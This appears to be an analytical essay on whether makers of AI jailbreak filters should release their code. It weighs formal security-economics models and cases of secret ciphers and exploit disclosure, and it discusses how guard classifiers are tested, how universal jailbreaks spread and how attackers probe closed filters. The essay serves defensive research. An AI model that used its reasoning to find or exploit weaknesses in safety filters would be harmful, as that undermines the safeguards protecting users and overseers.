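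The 2025 checklist, reprinted in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, has separate questions about whether a paper discloses enough information to reproduce its main results and whether it provides open access to the data and code. Authors may answer "No" to the question about code. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for not including code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

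A defense paper can therefore pass with clear instructions or hosted access, although neither lets a reviewer read the defense's code or rerun the authors' tests. This leniency is understandable, because some authors can't legally release their code, and a company facing a strict requirement might publish on its own website instead, perhaps with fewer details.

A stricter rule would also achieve little unless someone used the code. In Carlini's view, qualified reviewers should have caught SABRE's problems from the paper alone, since it reported results that no correct evaluation could produce. Volunteers at many top security conferences now check code separately from the ordinary review, but Heye and colleagues note that this is optional for authors.

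### What outsiders can establish by testing the product

Companies that withhold code can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that outsiders don't need it to prove that a filter fails. They can attack the live product instead. If someone finds a universal jailbreak and can repeat it, as in Anthropic's public demo, the company can't blame a faulty reimplementation. A test of the live product also covers thresholds, deployment errors and everything else a user would encounter, which a test of released research code would miss.

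Black-box testing is much less useful when it finds no way past the filter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find it. They point out that a defense that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand those with less, but not necessarily the reverse. Black-box testing can also make a weak defense look better than it is, as it did for one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

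Testing from outside also makes it hard to tell whether a refusal came from the guard or the main model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues could count the two separately because they ran the guard themselves and knew its exact message. They describe doing this from outside as a separate research problem. If most refusals came from the main model, a company that puts the same guard in front of a more permissive model may lose most of its protection.

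The product may also have changed since the paper came out. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an article from FICS, a cybersecurity research institute at the University of Florida, notes that perfect reproduction can be impossible in fields where the object of study changes over time. Once a company has replaced the version described in its paper, outsiders can test the new filter, but they can't check the published claim about the old one unless the company keeps a copy and lets them use it.

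### Relying on the maker's own tests

If nobody outside has tested a defense thoroughly, users and regulators have to rely on its makers' account. The makers choose the attacks, the testers, the grading method and when to stop. They may do all of this honestly and still be wrong. When an attack fails, developers who have spent months on a defense tend to believe that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues urge them to try as hard as they can at that point to show that it doesn't.

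The history of image classifiers suggests that this is difficult. Carlini, Rando and colleagues report that by early 2025, later work had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective. Researchers tend to examine defenses that look doubtful or come with bold claims, so that number is not a failure rate. Most of those defenses also came from small academic teams, whereas Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its filter for thousands of hours. Some companies now give outside assessors access under agreements, so regulators don't have to rely only on the company's own claims even when the code stays private.

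Many defenses have had neither kind of scrutiny. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a figure like ReCon's 1.78 percent would want to know who designed the attacks, whether they were adaptive, and how many harmless requests the defense refused at the same threshold. The developers could answer these questions in writing, but the regulator would need the code to check the answers.

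## Formal models of when secrecy helps the defender

Withholding code can hinder both attackers and the people checking a defense. Which group it hinders more depends on who is looking for flaws, what they hope to gain and what happens when they find one. Researchers in computer security, law and economics have used models to derive an answer from explicit assumptions. None of these models was designed for jailbreak filters, so how well the assumptions fit such filters matters as much as the results.

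### When secrecy slows everyone equally

The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The argument starts from the theory of software reliability. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and each remaining bug takes longer to find. If bug i has a chance of e^(−E_i × t) of escaping t random tests, then in a large program the bugs that remain cause failures at a rate of roughly:

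- failure rate after t tests ≈ K / t

K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing halves the rate at which the next person, friendly or hostile, finds a bug.

Now suppose that withholding the code makes bugs λ times harder to find. If the defenders did their t tests with the code and the attacker has to work without it, the attacker finds bugs at a rate of K / (λt). But if the defenders also worked without the code, their t tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests with it. The attacker's rate is then:

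- (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

Withholding the code slows testers and attackers by the same factor, λ, so the two effects cancel. If λ is 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the code removes only as many bugs as 2,000 hours with it, but an attacker needs five times as long to find each remaining bug.

One objection is that a company withholding its code can still use it for its own tests. Anderson replied that outsiders soon test a commercial program far more than the company does, because dozens of employees might test it for a year before tens of thousands of outsiders try it.

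The same formula shows how much outside testing a company would need. Suppose that its staff test for I hours with the code, and that publishing the code would attract O hours of testing from good-faith outsiders who would otherwise not take part. The attacker's rate is then:

- code withheld: K / (λI)
- code released: K / (I + O)

Withholding is better if O is less than (λ − 1) × I. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, a company whose staff had tested a defense for 1,000 hours would gain from publishing it only if this attracted more than 4,000 hours of outside testing. A filter on a famous product might attract that much, but an obscure research defense might attract none.

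The later version also lists the ideal conditions: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and developers fix them immediately. Anderson compares the result to the theorem that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount. In practice, small differences in the rules of European mobile-phone spectrum auctions led to huge differences in revenue. Such theorems are useful mainly because they show which departures from the ideal to look for.

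The assumption that flaws are independent suits AI defenses poorly, because finding one universal jailbreak is like finding thousands of bugs at once. Anderson gives an example of related flaws from banking. For about 20 years, nobody published attacks on the processors that protected cash-machine PINs, because few people outside the payment industry paid attention to these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

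When a system has many rare flaws, the attacker has an advantage because he needs to find only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will remove about 0.1 percent of the bugs, so they will almost certainly miss the one the attacker finds.

A language model accepts so many different inputs that its filter may well have this problem. If so, extra testers improve the filter very little, which weakens the case for publishing the code to attract them. Anderson also cites Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), which argues that if flaws are unrelated, disclosing and fixing them may do more harm than good, because patched software is hardly any safer and unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. A company that runs a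 filter on its own servers avoids leaving unpatched copies open to attack, since it can update the filter for everyone at once.

### What each attack teaches the attacker

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001) wanted to explain why military officers value secrecy and programmers distrust it. He compared a secret defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but if that intruder survives, or a companion sees the fall, later intruders will walk around it. The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another.

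One of Swire's examples is a program with 12 possible routes for a hacker, 11 of which contain a trap that freezes the program permanently. A hacker with a single copy has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the safe route. A hacker with plenty of copies can try the routes one by one and will lose an average of 5.5 copies before finding the safe one. If 100 hackers do this separately, they will lose about 550 copies in total, but only five or six if the first to succeed tells the others. The same arithmetic applies to an AI product that bans accounts, with banned accounts in place of frozen copies.

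Defenders can improve their odds by making every attack resemble a first attack. Swire suggested doing this by changing defenses unpredictably or shipping many slightly different versions of a program. The drawback is that each new version has to be at least as secure as the old one. For a guard classifier, that would mean repeating the tests for both jailbreaks and wrongly refused harmless requests.

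Unlike a pit, a hidden camera doesn't reveal itself to the people it films. A monitoring system that silently flags accounts for later review is more like the camera, while a filter that blocks requests is more like the pit, since every refusal gives the attacker some information. Swire's reasoning suggests that a company gains more by keeping the details of its monitoring secret than by withholding its filter's code, although an attacker who gets banned still learns that they were detected.

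Swire developed the model further in a 2004 article. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it classifies cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

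A filter's code resembles the open source case if attackers can freely test inputs on the product, and the information sharing case if the company quickly bans suspicious accounts.

The model ranks these effects only as high or low. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate.

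Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, another reply to Swire, argues that the kind of secret matters more than the amount of secrecy. A defense's designers can calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but not how much it would take to guess a hidden design. A company that withholds its training code is hiding a design, so it can't reliably predict how much time the secrecy will gain.

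### Who can use what a paper gives away

In Swire's model, attackers learn by attacking, but they can also learn from published research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks when publishing AI research causes more misuse than it prevents. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on the same two questions for defenders, as well as how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how much it costs to spread.

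Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new scientific idea helps highly capable people who had not quite reached it. Code is most useful to less capable people, because experts can reconstruct it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

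Shevlane and Dafoe present this as a diagram, but a simple formula gives the same shape:

- gain from publication = chance of being able to use the code × (1 − chance of getting it anyway)

The table applies the formula to three attackers, using invented numbers. Each cell shows the attacker's chance of being able to use the code, the chance of getting it even if the defender withholds it, and the resulting gain.

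| Attacker | Without coding agents | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5%, 0%, gain 0.05 | 50%, 20%, gain 0.40 |
| Skilled hobbyist | 80%, 30%, gain 0.56 | 90%, 80%, gain 0.18 |
| State | 100%, 95%, gain 0.05 | 100%, 99%, gain 0.01 |

On these numbers, coding agents make published code less valuable to the hobbyist, who can now rebuild it, but more valuable to the novice, who can now get it to run. Withholding code is therefore not necessarily pointless when rebuilding is easy, but it may affect different people.

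Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit that would be hard to give up. Software companies, by contrast, can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically.

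A filter on a company's own servers is closer to the software case, because the company can change it without asking users to do anything. The general conclusion about AI research therefore doesn't automatically apply to it. That conclusion applies better to a defense built into a model with public weights, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

But Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that attackers can use defensive knowledge. Their example is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to generate fake news so they could study how to detect it. Articles that got past the team's detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. For a guard classifier, this is mainly an argument against releasing the weights.

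They also reject the excuse that one publication makes little difference because someone else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same reasoning applies to withholding code. One defense released without code barely limits the field's ability to check claims, but if every developer withheld code, nobody could compare defenses properly.

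### Who still looks when looking is expensive

Shevlane and Dafoe take the attackers and defenders as given. Park and Park instead let people decide whether to look for flaws and where, and this turns out to affect who finds them. Each person in their model is either an attacker, who will exploit a flaw or sell it, or a good-faith researcher, who will report it. If several people examine the same system, the chance that person i is the first to find a flaw is:

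- p_i = w(s_i) / Σ w(s_j)

Here s_i is the person's skill, w is a weight that increases with skill, and the sum covers everyone examining the system. Two equally skilled people each have a 50 percent chance. Someone with twice the weight of their only rival has a two-thirds chance.

Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has an entry cost, k. The cost includes the work of figuring out how the system operates and, for researchers, the risk that its owner will sue. A person's expected payoff is:

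- payoff = p_i × prize − k

Attackers can make a great deal of money from a flaw, whereas researchers usually earn some professional credit and perhaps a modest reward. When finding a flaw takes more effort, researchers therefore tend to give up first, while those who expect the larger reward still search. Park and Park call this "selection". It gets stronger as more people compete, because each person's chance of being first falls, and only those who value a flaw most still find a closed system worth the effort.

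As a simplified example of this effect, suppose that one attacker and one equally skilled researcher can search a system for a flaw worth 10 to the attacker and 3 to the researcher. With the code, searching costs nothing, so both search and each finds the flaw first half the time. The table shows what happens as secrecy raises the cost.

| Cost of looking | Attacker | Researcher | Who finds the flaw first |
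|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (code released) | Looks, expects 5 | Looks, expects 1.5 | Each half the time |
| 1 | Looks, expects 4 | Looks, expects 0.5 | Each half the time |
| 4 | Looks, gains 6 | Stays out | Always the attacker |
| 12 | Stays out | Stays out | Nobody |

At a cost of 4, the researcher would lose money even without a rival, so the researcher drops out and the attacker has no competition. Secrecy therefore doubles the attacker's chance of being first, as it does at any cost between 1.5 and 10. It protects the system only when it raises the attacker's cost above the value of the prize.

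The threshold is lower if the attacker can target another system instead. Park and Park's simplest model has two people and two systems, one open and one closed. With the same prizes as before, an attacker who competes with the researcher over the open system can expect 5, while one who has the closed system to themselves gets 10 − k. The attacker therefore leaves the closed system alone once the cost k is above 5, or half the prize. This protects the closed system but makes the open one less safe. If k were 4, the attacker would choose the closed system and the researcher would have the open one to themselves. When k is above 5, the attacker also searches the open system and finds its flaw first half the time.

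Park and Park then extend the model to many people and many systems. They prove that an attacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in any closed system than in any open one, and that the reverse is true for a good-faith researcher. They assume that attackers tend to value flaws more than researchers do, especially among the most highly motivated people. They also assume that closed systems are harder to examine but still possible to break into, that both groups have the same range of skills, and that enough people take part.

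The proof also requires that some good-faith researchers, however few, can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone pays even a little, the proof can fail when the number of people is very large. Competition then reduces everyone's chances so much that only the most motivated people examine any system, and the mix of attackers and researchers may become the same in every system. Park and Park still expect open systems to do better with realistic numbers of people.

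They also estimated how many people the theorem requires. The table shows some of their upper limits on that number for one open and one closed system of equal value. In these cases, a fifth of the people are attackers, the most skilled person has twice the weight of the least skilled, and the average attacker values a flaw at 2.

| Average value to a researcher | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
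| 1.0 | 10 people | 10 people | 12 people |
| 1.5 | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| 1.9 | 31 | 54 | 222 |

A few dozen people are usually enough if attackers value flaws much more than researchers do, but it can take many more if the two groups value them almost equally. The highest of all the estimates is 4,303 people, for a case with larger differences in skill.

For some AI defenses, the assumption about prizes may be wrong. A criminal planning a large fraud may value a jailbreak far more than a researcher does, but a casual user who wants one forbidden answer probably values it less than a researcher who could publish it or claim a reward. If the prizes in the one-system example were reversed, a cost of 4 would deter the attacker but not the researcher. A company can also give researchers more reason to look by paying for reports. At a cost of 4, with the attacker still looking, the researcher needs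 a prize of more than 8 to make looking worthwhile, so a reward of just over 5 on top of the original 3 would restore even odds without the company publishing any code.

The theorem also doesn't account for how long a defense lasts. Park and Park measure security by who finds a flaw first, so a closed system that an attacker breaks after two years counts as less secure than an open one that an attacker and a researcher are equally likely to break tomorrow. Their model can therefore show that secrecy discourages checking, but not whether the delay to attackers is worth it.

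### Weighing the two delays

To answer that question, one can compare the harm that the delays prevent and cause. Let A be the harm from a week of attacks and T the harm from a week of trusting an unchecked defense. Withholding code is worthwhile if:

- attacker delay × A > verification delay × T

Suppose withholding delays attackers by 2 weeks and verification by 20. The condition becomes 2A > 20T, so withholding helps only if a week of attacks does more than ten times the harm of a week of trusting an unchecked defense. These delays are invented, but a large gap between them is plausible for Anthropic's filter, which lasted less than a week in the public demo and which nobody independently rebuilt, even partially, for five months.

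Even a ratio of ten may be too favorable to secrecy, because the calculation assumes that a delayed attack never happens. That may be largely true if the developer repairs the filter in the meantime, but otherwise attackers may do the same damage two weeks later. If only a quarter of the delayed harm is prevented for good, a week of attacks would have to be 40 times as harmful as a week of misplaced trust to justify secrecy.

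T depends on what people do because they trust the defense. If trust in a filter leads a company to release a more dangerous model or a regulator to drop another safeguard, T may be nearly as large as A. For a research prototype that protects nothing, both T and A could be close to zero. Withholding the code looks best when attacks would be catastrophic, nobody relies on the filter alone, and the company is repairing it.

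### How well the assumptions fit AI defenses

In all four models, openness helps the defender when someone fixes the flaws it exposes. Developers can often fix a particular jailbreak quickly, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5. The underlying weakness is much harder to fix, because a filter trained to block one technique may still miss similar ones, and a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests. If a filter has many rare flaws, as in Anderson's example of a million bugs, each repair fixes only one and leaves attackers almost as well off as before.

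Developers may also be slow to act. According to a 1985 study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and suggest that researchers may lose interest if nobody fixes what they report. They argue that this would strengthen their conclusion, since even fewer researchers would examine closed systems. But if the developer never fixes a flaw, it is also less useful for a researcher to find it before an attacker does. The attacker can still find it later, and the main benefit of the report is that users know not to trust the defense.

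How much attackers share depends on what they want. Hobbyists often publish jailbreaks for recognition, which lets others quickly repeat the attack. A criminal with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it private, because the developer may notice and block a method that many people use. Even public techniques may spread slowly. Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because unskilled attackers followed instructions step by step and got stuck if one step failed. An AI assistant that can explain the failed step would remove much of this protection.

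Rescorla cites a study of software flaws which found that total exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the exploits in the first 16 weeks occur in the first four. If jailbreaks follow a similar pattern, a developer has to respond within days or weeks to prevent most of the harm. But the pattern comes from software that many separate users had to patch, and a filter on one company's servers might behave differently.

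Cheap AI labor lowers the cost of examining a closed defense for attackers and researchers, but doesn't necessarily help both equally. In the one-system example, a fall in the cost from 12 to 4 makes the defense less safe, because the attacker starts examining it and the researcher still doesn't. A further fall to 1 brings the researcher back and restores even odds. Better coding agents could therefore make a secret defense less safe until rebuilding it becomes cheap enough for researchers as well.

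Attackers and researchers can probably both already afford to rebuild a defense that consists mostly of prompts and ordinary code. A filter that needs private data and long training runs is still expensive to rebuild, and a well-funded attacker may be able to afford it more easily than a university group. AI labor may reduce attackers' total effort much more than researchers', because researchers still need permission to test a live product, while attackers test without it.

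## The record in computer security: secret ciphers, secret scanners and published exploits

The formal models, including Park and Park's theorem, start from assumptions about what attackers and researchers want. Computer security provides several decades of real cases. Companies and standards bodies have kept ciphers secret for years before the designs became public, and economists have measured the effects of publishing working attacks.

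### What Kerckhoffs's principle says

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist and cryptographer, listed six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and, in the translation that Park and Park use, "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The third is that the people using the cipher can change the key whenever they like. The two requirements belong together because an army that loses a cipher machine can quickly choose a new key, while replacing the design means re-equipping every unit.

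Kerckhoffs's principle asks designers to make a system's security depend only on a small secret that they can replace. It does not require them to publish the rest. The US National Security Agency (NSA) keeps the designs of some of its ciphers secret, but a former official told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that the agency routinely assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

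The closest things a guard classifier has to a key in this sense are its thresholds, written rules and weights, though replacing the weights takes far more work than changing a key. A company can keep all of these private without violating the principle, as long as it would still rely on the filter after a leak.

### Four secret designs

GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that European networks began using in 1991, encrypted calls with a secret cipher called A5/1. An outline of the design leaked, and Ross Anderson posted it online in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner recovered the complete design from a phone. They found that the 64-bit keys they examined always had ten bits set to zero, which reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of 1,024. Within about a year, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and Wagner described an attack that an ordinary PC could run.

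The MIFARE Classic is a chip for contactless cards that Philips introduced in 1994 and its successor NXP continued to sell. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered most of its secret cipher from the chip. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands published a full analysis in October 2008, after NXP went to court to stop the paper and lost. The cipher's key had only 48 bits, and further weaknesses let an attacker copy cards without trying every key. NXP had sold about a billion of the chips by then. London had used them for its Oyster travel card since its launch in 2003, when no independent expert could have assessed the cipher for the city because it was secret.

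TETRA is a radio standard for police forces, emergency services and industrial operators. The European standards body ETSI introduced it in 1995 with a set of secret ciphers, which manufacturers could see only under a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue published an analysis after recovering the ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but internally shortens it to 32 bits. A computer that tries 100 million keys per second would need about 380 million years to try every 80-bit key, but only 43 seconds to try every 32-bit key. ETSI replied that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. Midnight Blue found no such fault in TEA2, the version for European emergency services, but ordinary buyers could not tell which cipher was weak. ETSI later decided to publish the whole set.

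NeuralHash resembles an AI defense more closely, because it is a neural network. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would use it to compute a short fingerprint of each photo being uploaded to the company's cloud storage, and compare the fingerprint with those of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple published a technical summary but not the network. However, iPhone software had included a version of it since December 2020, and 13 days after the announcement a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar posted a working copy. The same day, another researcher showed that two unrelated images could have the same fingerprint.

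Apple replied that the copy was not the final version and that its servers would run a second, secret check on any match. A company can respond the same way when someone breaks a rebuilt copy of its jailbreak filter. Outsiders never got to test Apple's complete system, because Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it the following year. Privacy objections were a large part of the reason, so the decision can't be attributed to the shared fingerprints alone.

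| Design | Introduced | Design public | Time in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1991 | 1994 in outline, 1999 in full | 3 and 8 years |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | 2007–2008 | 13 to 14 years |
| TETRA ciphers | 1995 | 2023 | 28 years |
| NeuralHash | December 2020, unannounced | August 2021 | 8 months, or 13 days from the announcement |

Secrecy lasted longest for the specialized radios, which few researchers owned, and ended fastest for NeuralHash, a controversial program on hundreds of millions of phones. A filter on a popular chatbot attracts as much curiosity as NeuralHash did, but its weights stay on the company's servers, so nobody can extract them from their own device.

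### Who may have known earlier

The table gives the date each design became public. The TETRA figure does not establish 28 years of protection, because an intelligence agency that broke the cipher would have kept quiet about it.

The public evidence on this is incomplete. Jan Arild Audestad, a Norwegian engineer who took part in the standards work, told the newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that British representatives had pressed for a shorter key for A5/1. If he remembers correctly, at least one government knew the cipher was weak before anyone used it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA could decode A5/1 traffic, but by then academics had long since broken the cipher publicly.

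The best clue for TETRA is a US diplomatic cable from 2006. An Italian manufacturer wanted to sell TETRA radios to Iranian police, and its representative reassured American officials that the encryption used fewer than 40 bits. People in the trade, and at least some officials, therefore had reason to know that the cipher was weak 17 years before its users found out. We can only infer that somebody used this knowledge to listen in. The case is weaker still for MIFARE Classic. The chips were cheap and easy to buy, and criminals could make money from free travel or access to buildings, but that doesn't prove that anyone broke the cipher before 2007.

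These cases also give a biased picture of secret designs, since a secret cipher usually becomes famous only when it fails. Skipjack, which the NSA designed in secret in the 1980s and declassified in 1998, is a counterexample. Academics soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not the full cipher. An organization with many expert reviewers of its own can therefore produce a good design in secret, although outsiders could not assess Skipjack until it was declassified.

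### The seeds nobody could explain

In another case, the design was public and only the explanation for it was missing. Much of the web relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses certain mathematical curves to create keys and digital signatures. In 2000 the US standards body NIST adopted a set of these curves. The designers had generated each one by putting an arbitrary number, the seed, through a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that is impractical to reverse. The output determined the shape of the curve.

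This procedure was supposed to rule out cheating, because nobody could start with a secretly weak curve and work back to a seed. But someone could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), gave no explanation for them. Suspicion was reasonable because the agency did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026).

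Jerry Solinas, who had worked on the curves at the NSA, remembered generating the seeds by hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. The colleague who wrote the code had forgotten the details too. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for identifying the seeds' origin.

Anthropic claimed the bounty on the NIST elliptic curve seeds in October 2026. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, mostly on dates in 1997, and not from a joke. The question had been open for 26 years, but once someone had described the method, Valsorda verified the answer with a separate program and published the result the day after Anthropic submitted it.

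The explanation is still incomplete, because the method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the rest are missing. Valsorda therefore calculated how much room for cheating this leaves. Suppose that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting point, and any of the first 16 curves that resulted:

- 63,072,000 seconds × 16 curves ≈ 2^30 choices

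The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that relied on about 2^70 choices, a trillion times as many. The new finding rules out that method.

The missing explanation probably did little harm to security. Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns even before October, partly because researchers had examined the published curves for 25 years without finding a weakness. It did damage public confidence, which Valsorda gives as one reason for offering the bounty. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) similarly says that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust". Robinson's organization, the nonprofit ISRG, received the prize money and runs services that depend on such trust.

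The NSA gained no security from leaving the seeds unexplained, since there was nothing to hide. A company that publishes a filter's thresholds or rules without saying how it chose them could invite similar doubts. The lost joke also shows that when material is withheld, the people who know it may forget it. A developer that plans to let someone examine a defense later needs to archive the code and settings now.

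### A published design that failed before anyone relied on it

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, submitted it to a NIST competition in which designers publish their proposals so that others can attack them. In May 2026, HAWK became one of nine candidates to reach the third round (The Hacker News, 2026).

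Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers offered as a practice target, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

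Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental, and no product used it, so nobody had to replace any equipment.

This is how open review should work, but it also shows the limits of openness. Expert reviewers missed the flaw in HAWK through two rounds of review over two years. Publishing a design lets people examine it but doesn't guarantee that enough of them will do so carefully. Now that AI models can do this work for $100,000, both attackers and defenders may examine published designs much more thoroughly.

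HAWK's designers could take that risk because nothing depended on the scheme. Commercial jailbreak filters rarely get such a trial period. Anthropic invited attackers to test a prototype of its 2025 filter and ran a public demo, but outsiders did not have the full design. A developer worried about publishing a live filter's code could publish a prototype's code first and fix any flaws reviewers found before relying on the method.

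### What happens after someone publishes an exploit

The strongest evidence for withholding comes from research on exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular software flaw. Several groups have studied whether attacks increase when information about a flaw becomes public.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet to attract and record attacks. They compared flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, and public with a patch available. Public flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks on average. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret until then, attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined.

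A patch can have this effect because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone can compare a program before and after an update and look for the flaw in the parts that changed. David Brumley and colleagues automated much of this work in 2008, generating exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches. A vendor that fixes a flaw without announcing it therefore still reveals a good deal about it, and users who delay the update are exposed. A filter on a company's own servers has less of this problem because attackers never receive a copy of either version.

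*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws disclosed publicly at once with flaws that first went through a more restricted channel. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach slightly more of the clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. This supports the claim that withholding delays attackers, but not that it greatly reduces the number of attacks.

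In 2020 the security company Kenna and the research firm Cyentia traced the history of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They concluded that when exploit code came out early, attackers gained a head start of about 47 days over defenders. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. A more basic problem with all such comparisons is that researchers and attackers both prefer to work on serious flaws in popular software, so some of the attacks would have happened without the published code.

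The time that secrecy can gain has also shrunk. The security company Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw:

| Period | Average time to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

Another company, VulnCheck, counted 432 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2025. For 32 percent of them, attackers had started on or before the day the flaw received its public entry in the standard catalog. These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, a small minority, so they do not show that attackers exploit a typical flaw within days. But for the flaws that matter most, if an exploit were withheld for two months, attackers would now often have their own before the two months ended.

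Flaws that nobody discloses can stay hidden much longer. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on more than 200 exploits for flaws that had been unknown to the vendors. These lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws. If that rate were constant, the chance of public rediscovery would be:

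- chance after n years = 1 − (1 − 0.057)^n

This comes to about 1.5 percent after 90 days, 44 percent after ten years and 81 percent after 28. A short delay while someone writes a patch therefore adds little risk, but a secret that has to last as long as TETRA's will probably not hold. The calculation leaves out people who found a flaw and kept it to themselves, and the data predate AI models that search for flaws. According to Anthropic's account of the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview had already found and exploited flaws in almost every program the company tried it on.

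### Exploit code and defense code

These studies are often the best empirical support for withholding code, but they concern exploits rather than defenses. An exploit is a finished attack. Someone has already found the flaw and worked out how to use it, and the program will probably work on every unpatched computer. An attacker who downloads defense code still has to find a flaw in it. Publishing defense code should therefore speed up attacks less than publishing an exploit does, unless the defense has an obvious mistake.

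The AI equivalent of an exploit is a working universal jailbreak. It may spread even more easily than exploit code, because a person can often use it by pasting text into a chat window. The exploit studies are a good reason for researchers to be careful with the exact wording of such a jailbreak, but they provide much less evidence about whether the developer should publish the training code of the filter it got past.

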